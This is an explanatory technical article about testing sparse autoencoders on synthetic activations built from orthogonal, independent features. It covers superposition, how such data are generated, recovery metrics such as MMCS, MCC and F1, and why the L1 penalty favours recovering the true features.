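# Testing Sparse Autoencoders on Orthogonal, Independent Features

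## Features, superposition and the missing answer key

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It breaks the numbers inside the larger network into a short list of pieces, and researchers hope that each piece matches one concept, such as tennis, France, or the start of a quotation. SAEs are among the most popular tools in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work on the inside. But nobody knows which concepts a language model represents, so researchers can't check an SAE's results against the correct answer. Instead, they make artificial data from concepts they chose themselves and test whether the SAE finds them. The simplest such data represents the concepts as directions at right angles to each other (orthogonal) and lets each one appear regardless of the others (independent).

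### Concepts as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of $d$ numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in $d$-dimensional space. Typically, $d$ is in the thousands. A feature is a concept that the model represents, and researchers usually model it as one direction in that space.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada". Its activation might be a sum of arrows for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun", each scaled by how strongly that feature is present. In symbols,

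$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M,$$

where $x$ is the activation, $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ (an arrow of length 1) and $z_i$ is its strength. For any one token nearly all the $z_i$ are zero. The claim that real activations have this form is the linear representation hypothesis.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) splits the hypothesis into two claims, that activations decompose into features that make sense separately and that each feature has a direction. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear. Computing a feature, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic, may take any amount of nonlinear computation. The paper bases its case partly on the old finding that arithmetic on word vectors works, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". It also argues that linearly represented features are easy for the next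 layer to use. Each neuron there computes a dot product (multiply two lists entry by entry, then add up), which can pick out such a feature in one step if the neuron's weights point in the right direction.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, since some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. The weak version is very hard to refute because it allows for such exceptions. Whether a feature appears linear can also depend on how the researcher defines it. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear readouts did poorly at telling black pieces from white (62–75% accuracy) but reached 99% at telling "my" pieces from "yours". Lee and colleagues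 conclude that a claim of linearity means little unless it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. With artificial activations, the features are known to be linear because the experimenter builds the activations as sums of directions.

### Superposition

A space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another. A language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues propose that networks use directions that are only almost at right angles, because the number of those can grow exponentially with $d$. They call this superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions. Superposition causes interference, so when one feature fires, the others look slightly active too.

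Three features in a plane are enough to see this. Put their directions 120 degrees apart, which Elhage and colleagues give as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features:

$$a_1 = (1, 0), \quad a_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad a_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The dot product of any two feature directions is $-\tfrac12$. You can read off a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, then applying a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

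| True strengths | Raw readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the false signals are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero and the readout is perfect. When two are active, each lowers the other's reading, and a weak feature can read as zero. When all three are active at full strength, the arrows cancel, so the activation is the same as if none were active.

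So the effect of overlap depends on how often features fire together. Suppose each of the three fires on half of all inputs, independently. Then 57% of the inputs with any active feature have at least two. If each fires on 5% of inputs, that share drops to about 5%. Sparse firing therefore makes overlap tolerable, because interference does damage only on rare inputs and the network gains an extra feature on all the others.

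Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn to store more features than it has dimensions through training alone. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were nearly always on, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so the false signals between them are positive and pass through a plain ReLU. The network can learn a small negative bias to remove them. Without the ReLU, the same network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

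*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, and a plain dot product must recover each feature's value to within a fixed error, then on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling $k$ roughly quadruples the dimensions required. None of this proves that language models use superposition, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over from their small networks to real ones. Most work on SAEs nevertheless assumes that language models do use superposition, and SAEs are designed to undo it.

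### Crowding, overlap and correlation

Discussions of superposition tend to conflate three conditions that can occur separately: more features than dimensions, feature directions that are not orthogonal, and features that activate together.

Superposition, in the strict sense, means having more features than dimensions. Some feature direction is then a linear combination of others, so no set of dot products can separate all the features on every input. The three features in a plane are an example.

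Directions can also overlap when the space has enough dimensions to keep them orthogonal. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", in a plane. If their directions are 60 degrees apart, with "cat" at $(1, 0)$ and "happy" at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, reading "cat" along its own direction gives a false signal of one half whenever "happy" fires. Reading it along $(1, -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3})$ instead gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". A matching vector exists for "happy", so a linear readout recovers both features perfectly, whatever their strengths. The best direction for reading a feature is therefore not always the direction that represents it. For an accurate readout, the dot product between one feature's reading vector and another feature's direction has to be small.

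Papers don't always distinguish this from superposition. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a large artificial benchmark for SAEs, measures superposition by finding each feature's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature, then averaging these values. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two features' unit-length directions, so the average is zero only when all the directions are orthogonal. "Cat" and "happy" would score 0.5, although two features fit in two dimensions without crowding.

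Correlated firing, unlike either of these, is a property of the data. Pictures that contain fur tend to contain ears and eyes, so those features fire together even if the network gives them perpendicular directions. Features can also be badly crowded and still fire independently. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave 400 independent features to a network with 30 dimensions. In trained networks, however, geometry can depend on correlation. The same researchers found that their toy networks tended to give correlated features orthogonal directions and to let features that rarely co-occur interfere, with opposite directions the favored arrangement. Anyone studying a real network therefore encounters geometry and correlation together, whereas with artificial data the experimenter can set each separately. This helps with diagnosis because an SAE that blends "fur" with "ears" may do so because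 the directions overlap or because the features co-occur, and fixing one cause may not fix the other.

### What an SAE computes

An SAE takes an activation $x$, converts it into a longer list $h$ that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$h = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $h$ is the value of one hidden unit, or latent. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent, and the dot product of that row with the activation (after subtracting the bias $b_{\text{dec}}$) measures how strongly the activation points in the row's direction. The bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the result, and the nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero. Each nonzero latent adds its column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, scaled by the latent's value, to the reconstruction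 $\hat{x}$. Ideally, every latent corresponds to one feature, so that its decoder column is the feature's direction and its encoder row detects only that feature. The number of latents is the SAE's width, and the average number active per input is its L0.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(h) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

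The first term is the squared reconstruction error. $S$ is a penalty on using many latents, and the optional last term revives latents that have stopped firing. The common designs differ mainly in how they keep $h$ sparse:

- L1: $\sigma$ is a ReLU and $S$ is the sum of the latent activations, so every bit of activity costs something. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this form.
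- TopK: the SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and zeroes the rest, with no penalty.
- BatchTopK: the SAE keeps the $b \times k$ largest latent activations across a batch of $b$ inputs, so one input can use more latents than another.
- JumpReLU: a latent's value passes through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and becomes zero otherwise, with a separate sparsity penalty during training.

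TopK and BatchTopK let the person training the SAE set L0 directly, while L1 and JumpReLU require adjusting $\lambda$ to reach the desired L0.

### No answer key

The loss does not include the true directions $a_i$. It rewards reconstruction and sparsity, on the assumption that the sparsest good description of the activations is the one the network itself uses. For a language model, nobody can check this assumption directly. Bricken and colleagues reported that they had looked for a metric to determine whether an SAE was working and had "yet to find anything satisfactory". A year later, Rager, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) wrote in *SAEBench*, a suite of SAE evaluations, that the field was mostly checking whether reconstruction had improved at a given sparsity.

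Reconstruction error is an unsafe basis for choosing between SAEs, because an SAE with the wrong features can score better than one with the true features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE limited to 5 active latents. Its squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE they built by hand with the true features as its weights and the same limit.

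Probing tests whether a simple classifier can predict a human label, such as the language of a text or a person's profession, from a handful of latents. It covers only concepts with labelled data, and these may not match the network's own features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, points out that "is the letter L" may be two features, one for the capital and one for the lower case. A perfect SAE would then get an imperfect score from a probe restricted to one latent. In automated interpretation, one language model writes a description of a latent and a second uses the description to predict when the latent fires. A high score means that the latent is easy to describe, but the network may not use it as a unit.

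These measures are also noisy. Chanin trained four slight variants of one SAE design on the language model Gemma-2-2b, three times each, and scored them on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics separated the variants more clearly than chance would, and four of those measured reconstruction. Scores on two other metrics, which measure how deleting selected latents affects a classifier, got worse as training went on when many latents were deleted. The most dependable metric was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets. Chanin had to use artificial data to check whether any of the metrics track the recovery of true features. Even then, automated interpretation couldn't be checked, because an artificial feature has no meaning to put into words.

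Agreement between SAEs of different widths provides more indirect evidence. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that, under a version of the linear representation hypothesis and with suitable sparsity, wider SAEs should recover more of the true features, starting with the most common. SAEs of different widths should therefore share many latents. In tests on two large text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents in SAEs of width 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE, up to width 131,072. This result is encouraging, but agreement is weaker evidence than a check against known answers, because SAEs trained on the same objective can share the same mistake.

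Artificial activations supply known answers. Bricken and colleagues called toy models of this sort "crucial to our early progress", and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their own benchmark as a "controlled lower-bound test", because an SAE that fails when the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Making the features orthogonal and independent also removes overlap and correlation. Researchers sometimes call this setting a baseline, meaning a control condition with the known obstacles removed, not a rival method for an SAE to beat. If an SAE fails in this setting, neither overlap nor correlation can be the cause. If it succeeds, but then fails when the experimenter makes two features fire together and changes nothing else, the correlation caused the failure.

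## How the artificial activations are made and recovery is scored

A test of this kind uses a generator to make activations from known features and a set of scores to compare the trained SAE with those features. The choice of score matters because an SAE can miss a feature entirely and still get 0.98 out of 1 on a common score.

### The generator

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write $f_i$ for the direction of feature $i$ and $m_i$ for its strength on a given input (the $a_i$ and $z_i$ of the earlier formula). With independent features, their generator works like this:

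1. Choose $g$ directions in $d$ dimensions, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. One way is to draw a random vector, subtract whatever part of it lies along the directions already chosen, and rescale the rest to length 1. After $d$ directions there is nothing left over, so $g$ can't exceed $d$.
2. Give each feature a firing probability $p_i$, a mean magnitude $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$.
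3. Decide which features fire. For each one, set $s_i = 1$ with probability $p_i$ and $s_i = 0$ otherwise, without looking at the other features.
4. Draw the magnitudes, $m_i = s_i \cdot \text{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \epsilon_i)$, where $\epsilon_i$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The ReLU prevents negative strengths.
5. Add up the results:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{g} m_i f_i.$$

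The first two steps happen once, and the other three repeat for every sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train each SAE on 15 million samples.

Here is one sample worked by hand, with four features in four dimensions:

$$f_1 = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1), \quad f_2 = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1), \quad f_3 = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1), \quad f_4 = \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

The firing probabilities are 0.25, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, which come from *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, an online post about a test with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. Every mean magnitude is 1 and every spread is 0.2. To decide which features fire, draw a number between 0 and 1 for each and check whether it is below the firing probability. Suppose the numbers are 0.11, 0.62, 0.03 and 0.48. Then features 1 and 3 fire. If their normal draws are $+1$ and $-1$, their magnitudes are 1.2 and 0.8, and

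$$x = 1.2 f_1 + 0.8 f_3 = (1.0,\ 0.2,\ 1.0,\ 0.2).$$

The SAE receives only those four numbers, and none of them corresponds to a single feature. Most samples are simpler than this one, since at these firing rates 64% have no active features, 32% have exactly one, and 4% have two or more. The average number of active features, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the true L0, is 0.4, the sum of the firing probabilities.

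Because the directions are orthogonal, a dot product with each one gives that feature's strength. For feature 1, $f_1 \cdot x = 1.2\,(f_1 \cdot f_1) + 0.8\,(f_1 \cdot f_3) = 1.2 + 0$. The four dot products are 1.2, 0, 0.8 and 0. Anyone who knows the features can therefore write down a perfect SAE without training, by using the $f_i$ as both the encoder rows and the decoder columns and setting the biases to zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this the ground-truth SAE. With a ReLU, it reconstructs every sample exactly, using only the latents whose features are present. If the directions overlapped, interference between them would cause errors.

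The ground-truth SAE serves as a baseline for reconstruction error, as in the comparison described earlier, and as a starting point for training. If an SAE starts at the correct solution and training moves it away, the loss must be lower for some other solution, and poor initialisation can't explain the failure.

### An older model with both signs

The generator extends the Bernoulli-Gaussian model from dictionary learning, an older field that looks for a set of vectors such that every signal in a collection is a combination of only a few of them. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, used that model to study when minimising an L1 cost can find the true vectors. Each coefficient in their model is the product of a standard normal draw and a yes-or-no variable, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The yes-or-no variable makes some coefficients exactly zero.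 A smooth distribution such as the Laplace would almost never produce an exact zero, and the minimum of the L1 cost would then lie near the true vectors but not exactly at them. Gribonval and Schnass chose the normal distribution mainly to keep the proofs simple.

The SAE version differs in that each feature has its own firing probability and all strengths are nonnegative. The sign restriction affects the scoring. When coefficients can take either sign, reversing both a vector and the sign of its coefficient leaves the data unchanged, so Gribonval and Schnass could only require recovery up to order and sign. With nonnegative strengths, only the order is arbitrary. A latent whose decoder points along $-f_i$ can only subtract feature $i$ from the reconstruction, so it hasn't recovered the feature in any useful sense.

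### The settings

The table compares the four-feature test in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* with variants from the same post and from *Sparse but Wrong*.

| Setting | Four-feature test | A changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | Orthogonal, 4 in 50 dimensions | 10 in 9 dimensions, with cosines of about ±0.1 |
| Firing together | Independent | One feature correlated with four others, from −0.5 to 0.5 |
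| Hierarchy | None | Feature 1 fires only if feature 0 does |
| Firing rates | 0.25, then 0.05 for the rest | Falling steadily from 0.345 to 0.05 over 50 features |
| Magnitude spread | 0 | 0.1 |
| SAE width | One latent per feature | 25 latents for 50 features |
| L0 | Left to a weak L1 penalty | Fixed at 1.8 when the true L0 is 2 |

The post gives three reasons for starting with orthogonal features. The task should be very easy for an SAE, every experiment can reuse the same directions, and the experimenter can see what the L1 penalty rewards without interference. The third reason is the most important. If the directions overlapped, the experimenter couldn't tell from the trained weights whether a latent responds to two features because the penalty favours merging them or because of interference. The post also calls most of the setup's details arbitrary and predicts that its conclusions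 would hold under other choices.

Changing only one setting at a time takes care because the settings are linked. Suppose a parent feature fires on 25% of inputs and a child on 5%, and the experimenter adds a hierarchy by deleting the child whenever the parent is off. The child then fires on only 1.25% of inputs. To keep its rate at 5%, the child has to fire on 20% of the inputs where the parent fires. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* holds the child's rate fixed this way, and the generator behind *SynthSAEBench* applies a similar correction automatically.

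To correlate features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* draws one normally distributed number per feature. The feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold, which is set so that this happens with probability $p_i$. Correlating the numbers changes how often features fire together, but not how often each one fires. If the numbers are uncorrelated, the procedure reduces to the independent draws in step 3.

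Not every published comparison changes only one setting. When *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* moves to overlapping directions, it also raises the number of features from four to ten and the L1 coefficient from 0.00003 to 0.03, because the larger value "seems to be necessary". Overlap alone may therefore not explain a difference between those two experiments. Some failures also occur only when two conditions change together. In the five-feature experiments of *Sparse but Wrong*, latents mix features only if the features are correlated and the L0 is too low. A researcher who started with independent features and a high enough L0, then changed only one at a time, would wrongly conclude that both changes were harmless. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this by varying the correlation while holding L0 at 1.8, then varying L0 while holding the correlation at 0.4 or −0.4.

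### Comparing directions

The most direct check is a pair of heat maps of the cosine similarity between each latent and each feature, with one row per latent and one column per feature. One heat map uses the latents' decoder directions and the other uses their encoder directions. An SAE can learn the features in any order, so the experimenter first reorders the latents to match the features. For a perfect SAE on orthogonal features, both heat maps then have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

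Both grids are necessary because the encoder determines when a latent fires and the decoder determines what it adds. Suppose a latent's decoder points exactly along $f_1$, but its encoder points along $f_1 - f_2$. The decoder grid looks perfect, but when features 1 and 2 fire together at equal strength, the encoder computes $1 - 1 = 0$ and the latent does not fire, even though feature 1 is present. The encoder grid shows this problem as a negative entry under feature 2.

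Heat maps work well for up to a few dozen features. Beyond that, researchers need a single number. Conjecture, an AI safety company, introduced the mean max cosine similarity to SAE research in 2022. For each feature, find the latent with the most similar decoder direction $w_j$ (scaled to length 1), then average over features:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g} \max_j \; w_j \cdot f_i.$$

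It works for an SAE of any width, because it ignores latents that aren't the nearest to any feature. A thousand useless latents would cost nothing. It also lets one latent count for several features. Take an SAE with four latents for the four features above, with decoder directions

$$w_1 = 0.8 f_1 + 0.6 f_2, \quad w_2 = f_3, \quad w_3 = f_4, \quad w_4 = f_3.$$

Features 1 and 2 share a latent, and two latents split feature 3. The largest similarities for the four features are 0.8, 0.6, 1 and 1, so the score is their mean, 0.85, even though the SAE doesn't distinguish feature 1 from feature 2. If there were 50 features and the other 48 were recovered perfectly, the score would be 0.99.

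Orthogonality makes it easier to detect when two features share a latent, because the latent can't closely match both. The squared similarities between one latent and a set of orthogonal features can't sum to more than 1, so two features that share a latent have an average similarity to it of at most 0.71. If the features were 20 degrees apart, a latent halfway between them would have a similarity of 0.98 to both.

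The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) rules out sharing by allowing each latent to match only one feature. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took it from independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals. For $L$ latents and $g$ features it is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, g)} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} |w_j \cdot f_i|,$$

where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings and a standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best one. In the example, feature 1 takes the shared latent and feature 2 has to take the spare one, which has no similarity to it. The score is $(0.8 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.70$. Random latents would usually score above zero, because a random direction in 50 dimensions has an average absolute similarity of about 0.11 with any given feature.

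Because of the absolute value, a latent that points in exactly the opposite direction from its feature gets a perfect score. That suits the older model, where signs are arbitrary, but not data in which strengths are never negative. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports MCC, but for its other main score it matches latents to features using only positive similarities.

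MCC can also compare two SAEs with each other, which makes it usable on real language models. Song and colleagues found that low agreement between training runs doesn't always mean poor recovery of the true features. With 160 latents for 80 known features, the SAEs scored 0.95 against the features but only 0.77 against one another, because several latents can match a feature about equally well and each run learns different ones.

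*SynthSAEBench* adds a score called uniqueness, which matches each latent to its most similar feature and divides the number of different features matched by the number of latents. In the example, latents 2 and 4 are both matched to feature 3, so the four latents cover three features and uniqueness is 0.75.

### Comparing when latents fire

All of these numbers depend on the decoder alone. As Chanin explains, the F1 score fills the gap by checking whether the encoder fires the right latents at the right times. It treats a latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is really present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires, and

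$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

If each latent in the example reads along its own decoder direction, the shared latent fires whenever feature 1 or feature 2 is present, which is 28.75% of inputs. Feature 1 is present on 25%, so as a detector for feature 1 the latent has a precision of 0.87, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.93. Feature 2 is rare, so confusing it with feature 1 lowers the F1 score only slightly.

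*SynthSAEBench* averages F1 over latents. The other three latents are perfect detectors, so the average is 0.98, even though no latent is assigned to feature 2. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* matches latents to features one-to-one and averages over features, which gives 0.73 if feature 2 counts as zero. An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing which average was used.

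Most papers also report explained variance, which measures reconstruction:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. With every magnitude fixed at 1, the example scores as follows:

| Score | Flawed four-latent SAE |
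|---|---|
| Mean max cosine similarity | 0.85 |
| MCC | 0.70 |
| Uniqueness | 0.75 |
| F1, averaged over latents | 0.98 |
| F1, averaged over features | 0.73 |
| Explained variance | 0.67 |

A perfect SAE would score 1 on every line. An SAE can explain the same share of the variance and still recover the features far less well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions and trained a BatchTopK SAE that explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8.

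### Does a matching direction do anything?

A more basic objection is that a matching direction doesn't prove that the latent has any causal role. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this with a toy network that compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and kept 22 of them. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on the network's activations, a good one with 4 active latents and a deliberately poor one with 13, and matched each feature to its most similar latent, ignoring sign. Bal then presented each feature alone and checked whether deleting its matched latent changed the network's output. The latent never fired for 17 of the 22 features in the poor SAE and 2 of the 22 in the good one, so deleting it had no effect.

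According to the abstract, up to 77% of features that passed a standard recovery threshold, a cosine of 0.90, were inert in this way. But only one of the 17 passed that threshold. In a more tightly controlled rerun, 3 of 18 recovered features were inert in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one. All five came from pairs of features pointing in almost exactly opposite directions. One latent lay along the shared line and fired for one feature of the pair, but its unsigned cosine was high with both, so the other feature was also counted as recovered. An orthogonal set contains no such pairs, and all five matches would have failed with a signed cosine.

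This is a small experiment by one researcher, with one training run per SAE in the rerun, so its inert fractions shouldn't be generalized to other settings. Its underlying point is still right, because decoder similarity can't show when a latent fires. Recall measures that directly on artificial data, and each of Bal's five latents would have had a recall of zero for the feature it supposedly matched when that feature appeared alone. The orthogonal generator can't test whether a latent matters to a network's later computation, because it produces activations without a network that uses them.

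## Why an SAE should recover independent orthogonal features

An SAE recovers the features in the simplest version of the test. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on 100 million activations from the four-feature data described above, with every feature firing at strength 1 and an L1 coefficient of 0.00003. The SAE learned one latent per feature. Each decoder column pointed along its feature, and each encoder row responded only to that feature.

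We need the arithmetic behind the result to see how far it extends beyond a run with four features. The arithmetic gives a limit on how often the features may fire and shows where the argument uses independence.

### Reconstruction can't choose the features

When the features are orthogonal, the true feature directions make a perfect encoder, as the ground-truth SAE showed. The reason training should converge to those directions is less obvious.

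Reconstruction error gives no reason to. Take two of the features and replace them with the diagonals between them:

$$g_1 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad g_2 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The diagonals also have length 1, are at right angles and span the same plane, so any activation $x$ in that plane is exactly $(g_1 \cdot x)\,g_1 + (g_2 \cdot x)\,g_2$. The same is true at every other angle of rotation. The ReLU doesn't rule these solutions out either. When $f_2$ fires alone, $g_2 \cdot x$ is −0.71, which a ReLU would set to zero, but the SAE's biases can add 0.71 to that latent on every input and subtract it again in the reconstruction.

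So the sparsity penalty has to separate SAEs that reconstruct the input equally well. In the four-feature test, it has almost no other effect because its coefficient is only 0.00003. The ground-truth SAE has no reconstruction error and an average L1 of 0.4, so its loss is 0.4 × 0.00003, or 0.000012. An SAE that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.4.

### What the L1 penalty prefers

Suppose two features each fire on 20% of inputs, independently and at strength 1. For each input, the table compares the L1 norm of the coefficients when the input is written in terms of the true features and when it is written in terms of the diagonals. The norm uses absolute values, so coefficients may be negative.

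| Active features | Probability | L1 with true features | L1 with diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 only | 0.16 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Feature 2 only | 0.16 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Both | 0.04 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The diagonals have a lower sparsity penalty than the true features when both features fire, and a higher one when only one fires. Sparse independent features fire alone much more often than together, so the true features have the lower penalty on average. The gap is wider in an SAE than in the table because latents can't be negative. With the bias shift described above, the diagonals' average penalty is 0.99.

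For a general firing probability $p$, the expected L1 norm of the latent activations is $2p$ with the true features and $\sqrt2\,(2p - p^2)$ with the diagonals. The diagonals give the smaller norm when $p$ exceeds $2 - \sqrt2$, or about 0.59.

Tilting only one direction gives a stricter limit on $p$ than rotating both together. Suppose the first direction stays on $f_1$ and the second tilts towards it by a small angle $t$. When feature 2 fires alone, the first coefficient must be about $-t$ to cancel the second direction's component along $f_1$, which adds $t$ to the penalty. When both features fire, the first coefficient can be smaller by $t$, which reduces the penalty by the same amount. Feature 2 fires alone with probability $p(1-p)$ and together with feature 1 with probability $p^2$, so the tilt lowers the expected penalty when $p$ exceeds one half.

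A frequency of one half is also a natural limit for an SAE with biases. If a feature of fixed strength is present on most inputs, a latent fires less often when the decoder bias always includes the feature and the latent subtracts it when it is absent. The most frequent feature in the four-feature test fires on 25% of inputs, well below both limits.

This argument assumes one latent per feature. An SAE with a spare latent could use it to represent features 1 and 2 together, which would reduce the L1 penalty on inputs where both fire, while keeping the separate latents for features 1 and 2.

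### What the penalty costs

The L1 penalty also makes every latent read low. Suppose a feature fires alone at strength 1, its latent has the right decoder direction and the biases are zero. If the latent's value is $a$, the loss on that input is

$$(1 - a)^2 + \lambda a,$$

which is smallest at $a = 1 - \lambda/2$. A feature of strength $g$ comes out as $g - \lambda/2$, and one weaker than $\lambda/2$ disappears. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* gives the loss of strength as $cd/2$, where $c$ is the L1 coefficient and $d$ the number of dimensions. The extra factor of $d$ appears if the squared error is averaged over dimensions instead of summed, so the same coefficient can mean very different amounts of shrinkage in different code.

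*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) treats shrinkage as a bias caused by the L1 penalty. Its design separates choosing which latents fire from estimating how strongly they fire. Shrinkage is negligible in the four-feature test, where a strength of 1 becomes 0.999985 with summed errors.

The formula assumes that decoder columns have a fixed length. Otherwise, the SAE could halve every latent and double its decoder column, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and cut the penalty in half.

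Shrinkage leaves the directions alone, but the penalty can also tilt them slightly. Chanin and colleagues analyse a family of SAEs in which latent 2 has the decoder direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$ and latent 1 has the encoder direction $f_1 - \delta f_2$. They use it for a feature that never fires without its parent. With independent features, there is one more case to count:

- If feature 1 fires alone, nothing changes.
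- If both fire, latent 1 has the value $1 - \delta$ and latent 2 supplies the rest. The reconstruction is still exact, and the L1 falls by $\delta$.
- If feature 2 fires alone, latent 1 is off and the reconstruction contains an unwanted $\delta f_1$, for a squared error of $\delta^2$.

Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both fire and $p_{01}$ the probability that feature 2 fires alone. The loss changes by

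$$p_{01}\,\delta^2 - \lambda\, p_{11}\,\delta,$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda p_{11} / (2 p_{01})$. For any positive $\lambda$, some tilt therefore lowers the loss. If the features are independent, $p_{11}/p_{01}$ equals $p_1/(1 - p_1)$, where $p_1$ is the firing rate of feature 1. At a rate of 0.25 that is one third, so the tilt is $\lambda/6$. (Including shrinkage, or rescaling the decoder column to length 1, changes only smaller terms.) With the coefficient in the four-feature test, the tilt is 0.000005, far too small to see on a heat map of cosine similarities.

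This calculation omits the decoder bias, which the trained SAE has. A small constant amount of $f_1$ in the bias reduces the L1 penalty on every input that contains feature 1, whereas a tilt in latent 2 reduces it only when feature 2 is also present. Once training has set the bias, the remaining error along $f_1$ averages zero over all inputs, since otherwise a different bias would reduce the loss. If the features are independent, the error also averages zero over the inputs where feature 2 fires, so tilting latent 2 does not reduce the loss further. The directions are therefore exact, and the strengths and the bias have errors of order $\lambda$. If feature 1 were more common when feature 2 is active, one constant could not correct the error both on inputs with feature 2 and on inputs without it, and some tilt would remain.

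### Theorems about complete dictionaries

Researchers in dictionary learning have proved more general versions of the argument for complete dictionaries, which have exactly as many vectors as the space has dimensions. The four-feature test fits this description because its activations, although they have 50 dimensions, all lie in the four-dimensional space that the features span.

Three of the papers study the same problem, which is to find the set of unit-length vectors that reconstructs noiseless data exactly with the lowest total L1 norm of the coefficients. The coefficients may be negative.

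Gribonval and Schnass proved that, under the Bernoulli-Gaussian model described earlier, the true vectors are a local minimum with high probability if they are close enough to orthogonal and there are at least on the order of $K \log K$ samples for $K$ vectors. Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, found almost exactly when the true vectors are a local minimum under this model with unlimited data. Orthogonal vectors are a local minimum if $p$ is below 1, but not at $p = 1$.

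That result has no limit of one half because the strengths have random signs. When both features fire, a small tilt lowers L1 if their signs agree and raises it by the same amount if they differ, so the two effects cancel on average, leaving only the increase in L1 when a feature fires alone.

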